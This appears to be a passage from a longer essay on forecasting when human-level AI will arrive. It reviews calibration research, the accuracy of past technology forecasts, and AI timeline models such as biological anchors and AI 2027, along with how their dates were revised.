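Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, reviewed the research and found nearly the same bias everywhere. Between 20% and 50% of true values lay outside ranges that should have missed only 2%. Moore and Healy, in *Trouble With Overconfidence*, call this overprecision. Citing Alpert and Raiffa, Soll and Klayman, and others, they report that 90% intervals contain the correct answer less than half the time. If people's errors follow a bell curve, someone whose 90% intervals contain the correct answer half the time would have to make them about 2.4 times wider to reach 90%.

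Stated ranges can be too narrow even when people have relevant data, so ignorance of obscure facts doesn't explain the problem. In a 1973 experiment that Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 31 people received extensive historical data on 14 quantities, such as the consumer price index at the end of 1970, and gave ranges for each, yet 42% of the true values fell outside their 98% ranges. For 11 of the 14 questions, copying the lowest and highest values in the data would have produced no misses. The other three series rose or fell steadily, and simple extrapolation would have come close.

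In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked information technology professionals and students at a Californian university to estimate ranges for quantities related to both the industry and the university. On their own subject, people gave ranges that were centered closer to the truth but narrower. The two effects canceled out, so experts' ranges missed the truth about as often as novices' ranges did. An AI researcher may therefore give a better central date than an outsider without giving a more reliable range.

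Some weather forecasters, who get quick feedback, did much better. Murphy and Winkler asked forecasters for ranges that the next day's high temperature should fall outside 25% of the time. It fell outside them 27% of the time in one experiment and 21% in another. But in a third experiment, which included forecasts up to five days ahead, 30% of outcomes fell outside ranges that should have excluded only 2%.

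Ranges also miss less often for nearer events, which forecasters know more about. In a simulated factory, graduate students predicted events one, two or three "days" ahead. Outcomes fell outside their outer limits 7% of the time at one day, 24% at two and 32% at three.

### What better questions and training change

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman suggested that overprecision occurs because people start with a best guess and don't move far enough from it when setting the ends of the range. The psychologist Gordon Pitz suggested another explanation, that people work through a hard problem in stages and, by the later stages, forget how unsure they were about the earlier ones. A forecaster who settles on a figure for the brain's computing power and then asks when computers will reach it can easily make this mistake.

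How often the truth falls inside a stated range depends a good deal on how the question is asked. In one experiment, people who named the values for given probabilities produced 98% ranges that missed the truth 34% of the time. When others were shown a value and gave the probability that the truth was higher, the miss rate was only 5%. Each group had fewer than ten people. Haran later developed a method that divides the whole range of possible values into intervals and asks for the probability of each one, which reduces overprecision and sometimes removes it. Experts can also be asked first for realistic limits and then how sure they are of them. *How To Survey Confidence* quotes a study in which this approach gave 80% intervals that contained the truth 68% of the time.

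In Grace and colleagues' AI surveys, asking for probabilities instead of years produced a later date for machines that can do every task. People give better ranges when asked for probabilities, which is a slight reason to prefer the later date. But the experiments behind that finding tested the width of people's ranges, not whether their central estimates were too early.

Telling people to be careful can backfire. In another study in the 1976 review, the experimenters urged 37 graduate students to make certain that their middle ranges contained half of the probability. Most of those who then adjusted their ranges narrowed them.

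Practice with feedback works better. Over four sessions, 22 students using one method reduced the share of true answers that fell outside their ranges from 50% to 6%, close to the ideal of 2%. Other groups improved only modestly after five or six sessions. In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) found that the benefit of training carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others, and that about a third of their subjects seemed to use probabilities quite well on some tasks before any training. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found that less than an hour of training improved accuracy in geopolitical forecasting tournaments by 6% to 11%.

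A forecaster who has practiced on other questions probably deserves more trust about AI, though how much more is uncertain because the practice may not carry over. A reader who doesn't know a forecaster's record has good reason to expect that a stated 90% range will contain the truth much less than 90% of the time, though a narrow range isn't always overconfident.

### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

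Technology forecasters have seldom given ranges, so their record mostly shows how many of their predictions came true. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared American predictions with their outcomes. Fewer than half had come true or were on the way to doing so. General technical expertise helped slightly at best, and expertise in the particular subject made no difference.

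The best-known list comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book in which Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute named one hundred technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight judges rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to "What were they thinking?" By their average ratings, about 45% of the forecasts were accurate. The futurist Andy Hines later assessed the list and found that 49% had clearly happened by the turn of the century and another 25% had come close.

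The forecasts were right about business computers and direct satellite broadcasts, and wrong about human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Each forecast covered 33 years, far longer than Simon's ten years or Good's ranges, and counted as correct if the innovation arrived at any time in that period.

Kahn and Wiener's confidence is less clear. They wrote that for each innovation someone responsible could argue "a great likelihood" of success before 2000, and that they would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90–95 of their 100 innovations to happen, or they may have thought that 90–95 of them each had a fairly high chance, perhaps 65% to 90%. He prefers the first because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations at even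 odds "give or take a factor of five", which means probabilities from 17% to 83%, so the main hundred should all have been above 83%.

If Kahn and Wiener gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 of them happened, their average penalty under the logarithmic score was 1.9 bits. Someone who gave every innovation a 50% chance would have had an average penalty of one bit. But Muehlhauser points out that many of the forecasts were too vague to judge well, that nobody asked other experts of the time for comparison, and that Kahn and Wiener say in the book that they were not trying to predict any particular aspect of the future.

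Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts on computers and communication were right, compared with fewer than about half in every other field. He explains that these technologies were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow.

### Dating a falling price

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied how far cost trends can be trusted, using technologies from transistors to Japanese beer. In their model, the logarithm of a cost falls by the same amount each year, plus or minus a random change. Later years don't correct for these random changes, so forecast errors accumulate.

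Suppose a forecaster has *m* yearly changes to learn from and looks *τ* years ahead. If we measure errors in units of the typical yearly jolt, the average squared error is

(*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) × (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

The first *τ* is the effect of future jolts, which no amount of past data can remove. The *τ*²/*m* appears because the forecaster has to estimate the rate of decline from a limited record, and a small error in that rate matters more the further ahead the forecast looks. The fraction in front accounts for the need to estimate the size of the jolts too. The table takes square roots to give a typical error.

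| Years ahead | 5 past changes | 16 past changes | 33 past changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 jolts | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| 20 | 14.1 | 7.2 | 5.9 |

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from each point in the past, using the five most recent yearly changes, and compared them with what happened. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to twenty years ahead, for 53 technologies. The squared errors grew with the length of the forecast as the formula predicts, but they were about twice as large as predicted because good and bad years tend to come in runs. When Farmer and Lafond added one parameter to account for this, with the same value for every technology, the model described the whole spread of errors well.

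They chose that number to fit the errors, which makes the test a little easier than it sounds. They also left out 13 technologies whose costs showed no clear decline, including nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. Someone forecasting a young technology doesn't know whether its costs will clearly decline.

The model can also give a range of dates for reaching a chosen price. The price of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year, with typical random variation of about 15%. With the correction for runs of good and bad years, the model gives a 50% chance that the price will be down to about a seventh of its 2013 level after twenty years. The chance is 5% after about nine years and doesn't reach 95% until about seventy years, much further ahead than the forecasts Farmer and Lafond tested. Transistor prices fell by about 40% a year, with typical random variation of about 24%.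 For a thousandfold fall in transistor prices, the same calculation gives a 50% chance after 14 years and a 90% interval of about ten to twenty years.

The transistor range is narrow because the price fell quickly relative to its fluctuations. This supports Moravec's reliance on the trend for computer hardware, but even with a precisely defined target and decades of data, the 90% interval for an event 14 years away is ten years wide. Forecasts of human-level AI have the added uncertainty of how much computing power it needs.

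Experts seem to give narrower ranges than trend-based forecasts do. Farmer and Lafond thought that individual experts' ranges for the cost of solar electricity looked narrow compared with their own, and they note that forecasts of American nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for decades. Agreement between two trend-based methods is also weak evidence that either is right. A later study, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product people had made, and found that the two usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

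The date of a first invention is harder to forecast than a price because there are no earlier values to extrapolate from. Before the first airplane, a forecaster could plot something related, such as engine power per kilogram, but she also had to know what value would be enough for flight. In the solar example, forecasters knew the target, had measured the distance to it, and could use 52 other technologies to estimate how large the errors usually are.

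### Flight and the chain reaction

People who think nobody can date an invention until about two years beforehand often rely on two stories. In the first, Wilbur Wright told his brother Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, and the brothers flew in 1903. The quotation is genuine, but it comes from Wilbur's 1908 speech to the Aéro-Club de France, in which he used it to explain why he had given up making predictions. In 1901 the brothers had just finished a discouraging season with a glider that produced much less lift than they had calculated from published tables. Fred Kelly's 1943 biography, which Orville authorized, gives the remark as "a thousand years". The two versions suggest that Wilbur was expressing disappointment, and neither shows what chance he would have given of flying by 1903. In autumn 1901 the brothers built a wind tunnel and measured lift themselves,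 which soon gave them better grounds for an estimate.

The second story is that Enrico Fermi dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1939, less than four years before he ran the first reactor. According to the physicist Leo Szilard, Fermi called it a "remote possibility" and, when Isidor Rabi asked what that meant, said ten percent. Fermi gave no date, and events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten. Physicists had only just discovered that uranium atoms split, and didn't yet know whether the splitting released enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction. Experiments showed within months that it probably did.

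In a 1933 speech, Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked to the transformation of atoms for power was talking "moonshine". He was discussing bombarding atoms with protons, which did turn out to be a poor way to produce energy. Leo Szilard recalled that reading about the speech made him wonder how Rutherford might be wrong, and he soon thought of a chain reaction driven by neutrons.

Both cases became famous because a great inventor or scientist had doubted something that then happened. People rarely repeat stories of experts who said "fifty years" and were right. Choosing different cases would suggest the opposite lesson. In 1901 the novelist H. G. Wells wrote that a successful airplane would fly "very probably before 1950", and in a 1914 novel he had a scientist learn to release atomic energy in 1933. Hand-picked cases can't establish either that forecasts usually fail until two years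 before an invention or that novelists can see decades ahead.

The stories are still evidence that being close to the work doesn't guarantee a good estimate while a crucial fact is missing. The end of the nuclear story also fits what Farmer and Lafond found. While building the reactor in 1942, Fermi's team measured the neutrons as they added each layer of graphite and uranium. They knew the value they needed and could predict to within about a layer when the reaction would sustain itself.

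### AI milestones scored in 2023

Some of AI researchers' forecasts of narrow milestones can now be checked. In the 2016 survey, Grace and her colleagues asked 352 researchers about 32 tasks. Alexander scored the answers seven years later in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no overall bias, with six forecasts too early and six too late. Only one task, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside the range between the years by which researchers gave AI a 10% and a 90% chance of success, because AI had still not done it. Alexander calls this range a 90% interval, but it should contain the truth 80% of the time.

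That result was good partly because he checked it before most of the forecasts for harder tasks had come due. The researchers' median date for AI to prove theorems worthy of top mathematics journals was 2066, and AI has done that about forty years early. The even balance also hid opposite errors in different fields. Planned Obsolescence, a blog about the future of AI, reported that AI had advanced more slowly than the researchers expected in games and robotics, and more quickly in language and programming.

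Grace repeated the questions in summer 2022, and this time the forecasts looked far too late. Nine milestones had happened sooner than the median forecast and none later. Eight of the nine had happened before the year by which the researchers gave them a 10% chance. ChatGPT achieved five of them about three months after the survey closed, although the researchers had expected those five to take between four and ten years. Three others had already happened before the survey. One of these was poker, which the researchers expected AI to master in 2027, although a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019.

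The count of nine to none exaggerates the bias. Every median date in the 2022 survey was 2024 or later, so no forecast could have counted as too optimistic in 2023. A fairer test is how many of the 32 milestones arrived before their 10% years. If the forecasts were calibrated, we would expect about three at most to do so, but eight did. The forecasts were still too late, though by less than the first count suggests. One product caused most of these misses, so they are closer to one large surprise than to eight separate ones.

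Grading the forecasts involves judgment too. Alexander counts two milestones, transcribing accented speech and building a 3D scene from video, as achieved when scoring the 2016 survey but not when scoring the 2022 one. He also found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2) between the tasks the researchers expected AI to master soonest and the ones it did master. This is a worse flaw than a general bias, which a later reader could correct by moving every date.

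### Forecasting contests

People who specialize in forecasting may do better than AI researchers. In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, with prize money and questions spanning six months to more than six years. In *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, Prieto (2023) scored the forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasts showed no bias overall, but forecasters underestimated scores on benchmarks, which are standard tests of AI ability, and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers.

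About 70% of the crowd's forecasts scored better than spreading probability evenly over the allowed range. They averaged a score of 0.70, well below the site's usual 2.17 for numeric questions, perhaps because AI is harder to forecast or because these questions attracted less effort. When the crowd was too optimistic, the outcome fell in the lowest tenth of its distribution more often than in the next four tenths combined. In a calibrated forecast, it would fall in the lowest tenth only a quarter as often as in those four. Similarly, in an earlier analysis from July 2021 that Prieto cites, only two of the outcomes for 16 numeric AI questions fell in the middle half of the forecast, where eight should have.

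In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor of machine learning, ran a contest to predict AI scores on two tests that were very hard for models at the time. Planned Obsolescence reports the results for June 2022. On MMLU, a set of exam questions from many subjects, skilled forecasters expected a score of 57%, and the best model got 68%. On MATH, a set of high school competition problems, they expected 13% and thought anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best model got 50%. Steinhardt had expected an even lower MATH score than the forecasters did.

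A year later he published new forecasts for July 2023, and the outcomes fell near the middle of his distributions, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. Two results can't prove that he was calibrated, but he seems to have learned from a large error that soon became apparent, as the students in the experiments learned from feedback.

Superforecasters still underestimated progress on both tests in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of late 2022, where experts and superforecasters discussed their forecasts. Steinhardt argues that the machine learning researchers there did reasonably well. The experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost only $100–180 million, while a Planned Obsolescence post predicted that one would pass $1 billion by 2025. A reader of that post found that the experts had started with much higher figures and lowered them after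 talking to the superforecasters. If the experts' first estimates were closer to the truth, the discussion brought the two groups closer together but made the experts' forecasts less accurate.

### The forecasts for 2025 and 2026

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI trends, began collecting forecasts for 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers of 421 people, mostly early in their careers and worried about AI. The first three rows of the table cover tests of machine learning research, programming and computer security, and the next two cover tests of ordinary computer use and hard mathematics.

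| | When the survey opened | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

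The benchmark forecasts are impressive, since scores were rising very fast and two medians were almost exactly right. Some respondents had help, because OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open and raised the best known FrontierMath score to 24%. Respondents did worse on effects outside the laboratory, predicting about half the actual revenue and three times the actual public concern. Part of the revenue error came from an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI estimates that a correct one would still have led to a forecast of no more than about $19 billion. The review compares medians with outcomes and doesn't report how often the outcomes fell inside people's ranges.

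Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public predicted the slowest progress, and AI experts were more accurate but still predicted progress that was too slow. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. Todd thinks a reader would have done well to expect what these leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

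He was just as critical of his own forecasts. In August 2025 he joined the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. It scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. He also predicted a score of 23% on a programming test by the end of 2026, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Of the five forecasts whose ranges he checked, three were on course to contain the outcome, and the other two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Superforecasters had also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning at a rate of $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed that level by July.

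Forecasts about mathematics had the largest errors. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one, on the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

He attributes many of his misses to often choosing a number halfway between the old trend in AI progress and the faster one that began in 2024. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend would last, but it did. He also came to see that a rise from 2% to 4% on a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. His forecasts improved after he corrected both mistakes.

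Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on economic growth or employment by now. His forecast of $225 billion in AI revenue by the end of 2026 may turn out too high. Events have moved at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, an aggressive scenario, but its revenue forecast was too low. It put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion for September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

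### Whether short-range results help with distant dates

The founders of AI expected progress too soon, and most of the forecasters of the past five years expected it too late. Because the direction of the error has changed, adding the same correction to every forecast wouldn't work. A forecaster who added years in 2021 because of the mistakes of the 1960s would have made the errors about MATH and mathematics worse, while subtracting years today means assuming that the recent pace will last, which the forecasters of early 2025 couldn't settle.

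The size of the correction also depends on what one measures. Todd expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a FrontierMath score that it nearly reached in 13 months, so progress was about four or five times as fast as he thought. Most forecasters expected people to do 4% of work tasks with AI's help by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. The FrontierMath result is a strong reason to expect human-level AI sooner if such AI depends mainly on solving hard, well-defined problems, but the work-task figure is more relevant if it depends on handling everything that people do at work.

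Accuracy in forecasting benchmark scores doesn't show which of these views is correct. In Epoch AI's review, the people who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 predicted higher scores than the others, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Epoch AI explains that someone can expect scores to rise quickly and still expect human-level AI to take decades, because she thinks benchmarks leave out most of what matters. She and a colleague who expects it sooner disagree about how test scores relate to general ability, and another year of scores may not settle that.

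The short-range record is more relevant to forecasts for the next year or two. A forecaster who says that AI will be able to replace the best AI researchers in 2027 is forecasting about as far ahead as the people in AI Digest's survey, and can use the same trends. But unlike them, she has no score that counts as success. Steinhardt knew what 50% on MATH meant, but nobody has measured how far today's systems are from replacing a research team.

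The experiments on overprecision give a rough way to adjust a range when we know nothing about the forecaster's record. Suppose someone gives 90% to human-level AI arriving between 2027 and 2031. If her ranges are like those in the experiments, this one has about a 50% chance of being right. The other 40 percentage points have to go after 2031, because almost no time is left before 2027, so her median moves later. If she had instead given 90% to 2045–2050, those 40 points could go on either side of the range, and the forecasting errors of the past five years are a reason to put many of them before 2045.

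## Probability models since 2020 and how their dates moved

Forecasters can predict test scores fairly well and still disagree about how those scores relate to human-level AI. Since 2020, several researchers have written their view of that relationship into explicit models, as The Uncertain Future tried to do in 2009. These models take a number or a probability distribution for each input and calculate a distribution of arrival dates, so other people can see which inputs matter most. Those who built the best-known models have also published their revisions, so we can compare how far their dates moved with how wide their ranges were.

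### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which Yudkowsky answered with his dialogue, forecast when transformative AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Unlike Moravec, she estimated how much computation it would take to train a mind, not just run one, and when somebody could afford it.

She started from an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and allowed a machine ten times as many in case its design was less efficient. To estimate how much computation training would take, she used six comparisons with biology, which she called anchors, and weighted each by how likely she thought it was to be right.

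| Anchor | What training has to match | Rough number of operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What one brain computes while growing up | 10²⁴ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A brain-sized network learning from tasks that take seconds | 10³⁰ | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with tasks that take hours or days | 10³³ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with tasks that take months or years | 10³⁶ | 15% |
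| Genome | A network with about as much adjustable information as the human genome | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | What all animals' nervous systems computed over evolutionary history | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% was the probability that none of these amounts would be enough. The lifetime figure is 10¹⁵ operations a second multiplied by 10⁹ seconds (about thirty years), which gives 10²⁴ operations. For the neural networks, Cotra multiplied the operations per second by the number of examples the network needs and by how long it must work on each one before it gets feedback. If the feedback takes a thousand times longer, training requires a thousand times as much computation.

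Training GPT-3 had taken about 10²³ operations. Cotra put nearly two thirds of her probability on amounts at least ten billion times larger, so she had to estimate how soon anyone could pay for them. She expected the price of computation to halve about every two and a half years, and better algorithms to halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. She expected the largest training budget to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years until it equaled 1% of US GDP.

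Putting these together, she got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. This is a wide range, with the middle 80% running from 2031 to some time in the next century.

### A bound or a best guess

Yudkowsky thought the width of the range didn't matter. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, he argues that Cotra's inputs may describe properties that the first real AGI won't have. Suppose someone in 1880 had used the muscle power of birds to estimate when people would fly, and had given a sixty-year range. The range would have looked cautious, but its middle and both its ends would have been based on a quantity that had little to do with the date.

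Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, replied that the model was useful for bounding the date and was never meant to pinpoint it. Training an enormous network by brute force is a wasteful way to build AI, but it might work. By the time anyone can afford it, somebody will probably have built AI by that method or a cheaper one. If so, the calculation gives a soft upper limit on the date, whatever method is used. Cotra had made this argument in the report, but she also listed reasons the model's dates might be too early, such as the time needed to assemble data and test a system. On balance, she treated them as a rough central estimate.

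An upper limit is a reason to doubt very late dates, but it doesn't show whether 2030 is more likely than 2045. Karnofsky's median was around 2060, later than Cotra's, because he thought extraordinary forecasts carry a burden of proof. He knew others who had read the same report and put their medians no more than fifteen years away.

Even the upper limit assumes that brute force can work. Yudkowsky doubted this and expected little from a larger GPT-3, while Karnofsky thought something close to a scaled-up GPT had a good chance of succeeding. The evidence so far favors Karnofsky, though newer training methods may explain some of the progress.

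In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky describes the thirty-year median as a bad belief that controlled how Open Philanthropy spent its money. A commenter who had worked at a research center it funded replied that the median made little difference to technical grants, because people prefer to work on scenarios where AI comes soon, which are easier to influence. He considered biological anchors a bad way to predict timelines, but better than every other method people had tried. Another commenter pointed out that the best available argument can still be too weak to change anyone's probabilities much. That objection is hard to answer, and it applies to every model in this chapter.

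### The inputs that proved wrong

Cotra moved her own median to 2040 in 2022. Four years later, Scott Alexander reviewed her report in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and found that most of its strange parts had held up. AI had improved because companies built giant data centers, as Cotra expected. The anchors, which had drawn much of the criticism, hardly affected the date because the highest and lowest cancel out. Keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives nearly the same date.

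Most of the error came from underestimating progress in algorithms. Cotra had relied mainly on one paper, which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can improve faster on a narrow problem with a clear benchmark than on something so broad. She projected that algorithms would become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but Epoch AI's estimate for the following years was 3 times. Later research found that apparent progress is much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and matching AlexNet had become an easy task.

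Cotra had written that she had spent the least time on algorithmic progress. The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed this early and warned that a complicated model could depend almost entirely on one or two rough guesses.

John Crox, who compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's data in 2025, also found smaller errors in the growth of computing, all of them underestimates. Together, Cotra's inputs implied that effective compute (computation adjusted for better algorithms) would grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of 10.7. Her underestimate of algorithmic progress accounts for about three quarters of the shortfall on a logarithmic scale. A trillionfold increase takes 22 years at the slower rate and under 12 at the faster one. Cotra's median was later still because she expected growth in spending to slow.

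The commenter who defended biological anchors instead blamed Cotra's failure to allow for AI speeding up AI research. Tom Davidson added this effect in 2023, and the median moved from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put the new growth rates into Davidson's version, the median moved to 2030. That recalculation includes the speedup from AI, so it can't show that better inputs alone would have been enough, although Alexander thinks correcting the rate of algorithmic progress would have come very close.

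Cotra's range was wide, but her model still gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as the ones many forecasters now consider most likely. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, explained why in a critique written about two years after the report. Cotra had put wide distributions on the computation AI would need, but she had used single fixed values for how fast prices would fall and algorithms would improve. Those fixed values made the model much too narrow because they left out uncertainty she had not noticed.

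### AI 2027 and its critics

By 2025 forecasters had another way to estimate how far away human-level AI was. METR had begun measuring AI's "time horizon", the length of coding tasks it could complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a person would need. New forecasting models extrapolated the trend in time horizons without having to compare computers with brains.

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a detailed story in which AI takes over AI research and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They drew on trend extrapolations, war games, expert feedback, and Kokotajlo's experience working at OpenAI, and they gave numerical forecasts in appendices. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says they had given perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to one important detail, the goals their fictional AI ends up with.

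By the time *AI 2027* came out, the year in its title was earlier than both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. Lifland's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed* (2026) gives those medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when drafting began in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 in February 2025. The scenario's date was closer to a most likely year, which comes before the median when a distribution has a long late tail. Writing a forecast as a story can also make the date earlier. If each of five steps will most likely take six months but takes nine on average because some delays are very long, a story that uses the most likely length for every step will cover two and a half years, while the average total is almost four.

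Newspapers often missed the difference. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported in January 2026 that the group had delayed its forecast from 2027 to the 2030s. Lifland objected that this compared the most likely year in the old forecast with the median in the new one, and that the new figure came from his own settings for the model, not Kokotajlo's.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal published the main critique of the numerical forecasts. One of the two models for a superhuman coder, an AI that can do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply, extended METR's trend. In many of its simulations, each doubling of the time horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many doublings fit into fifty months, so the horizon becomes infinite by then whether it starts at fifteen minutes or fifteen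 seconds. The date therefore depends on the assumed 10% and hardly at all on what AI can do today. titotal thought the reasons for choosing this curve were weak and pointed out that quite different curves fit the few available measurements.

Kokotajlo and Lifland paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and agreed to fix most of them. They argued that the trend should bend upward, because if AI will someday outperform people on tasks of every length, the horizon has to become infinite at some point. This is a good reason to expect a bend, but it doesn't show when it will happen. They also still thought that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility. That could be true despite titotal's criticism, since a 15% or 20% chance would qualify. The models' medians of 2027 and 2028 needed much better support, and Lifland hadn't adopted them. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030,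 because he thought the model might be confused or leave something out.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

In July 2025 Lifland moved his median for expert-level AI from 2031 to 2033, partly because of corrections to the model and partly because of evidence that AI tools had slowed programmers down. That December the group replaced the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new one, which simulates AI research in three stages.

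The first stage ends with an Automated Coder, which can replace a leading AI company's whole coding staff. The model extends the time horizon trend to the length the forecaster thinks this requires, adjusting for slower growth in computing, AI's help with research, and the chance that doublings get easier. In the second stage, AI improves at "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments and learn from them, until it matches the top human researcher. The group calls this a Superhuman AI Researcher. In the third stage, AI improves itself, and the gains either speed up or run out. The model runs many simulations with different settings to get a range of dates.

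The new model's estimate for full coding automation was three to five years later than the April model's. Most of the change came from better modeling of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all the coding. The group said that improving the model had changed its views more than any new evidence about AI had. A range calculated from the April model could not have accounted for later changes to the model itself. The group also warned that only some of the inputs were based on data and that the rest were intuitive guesses.

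Four months later, the dates moved earlier. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. METR had revised its measurements. It had earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but *METR Time Horizons* describes the new growth as about tenfold a year, or a doubling roughly every three and a half months. The two forecasters cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one because he was so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

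One of these two changes came from measurements and the other from a strong impression of a new product. Together they make a difference of about two years in a rough calculation. Suppose AI can reliably do tasks that take a person one hour, and a working year has 2,000 hours. Reaching tasks of three working years takes 12.6 doublings, or almost six years at 5.5 months each. Reaching tasks of one working year takes 11 doublings, or under four years at 4 months each.

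The group also calculated that events had moved about 65% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, which would put the Automated Coder in 2028. Second Thoughts objected that this average depended heavily on benchmark scores and data centers, while AI's measured speedup of software work was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the scenario's forecast.

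By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) were acknowledging "huge weaknesses" in the time horizon method, the main input to their forecasts, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Nobody knew what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. Nathan Witkin had gone further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the measurements provide almost no evidence on such questions because computers score the tasks automatically, mistakes rarely have consequences, and the human completion times come from a small, unrepresentative group.

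The group preferred to use uplift instead, meaning how many times faster AI makes a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated an uplift of 2 in August 2026. He expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thought an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

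Like dates derived from computing power, this one is insensitive to errors because the assumed growth is so fast. Kokotajlo's lower limit for the current uplift was 1.04, the low end of a METR study, while a survey of Anthropic's staff had averaged 4. The survey's excess over 1, which would mean no uplift, is 75 times the study's, but it moves the date only from the spring of 2030 to September 2027. The assumed doubling time is less well supported than that narrow spread suggests, because it rests largely on surveys in which Anthropic's employees reported an uplift of 1.25 and then, seven months later, of 4. The group suspected that the employees were exaggerating. METR (2026) had already criticized another Anthropic staff survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions, and noted that people find it hard to give calibrated answers about such things.

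A third method used revenue. All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as some reason for more confidence. But the methods were not fully independent, because the same people chose the inputs for each. They admitted they might have been subconsciously steering towards dates they already believed. Lifland had looked at the results of the simple uplift model before choosing his inputs for it.

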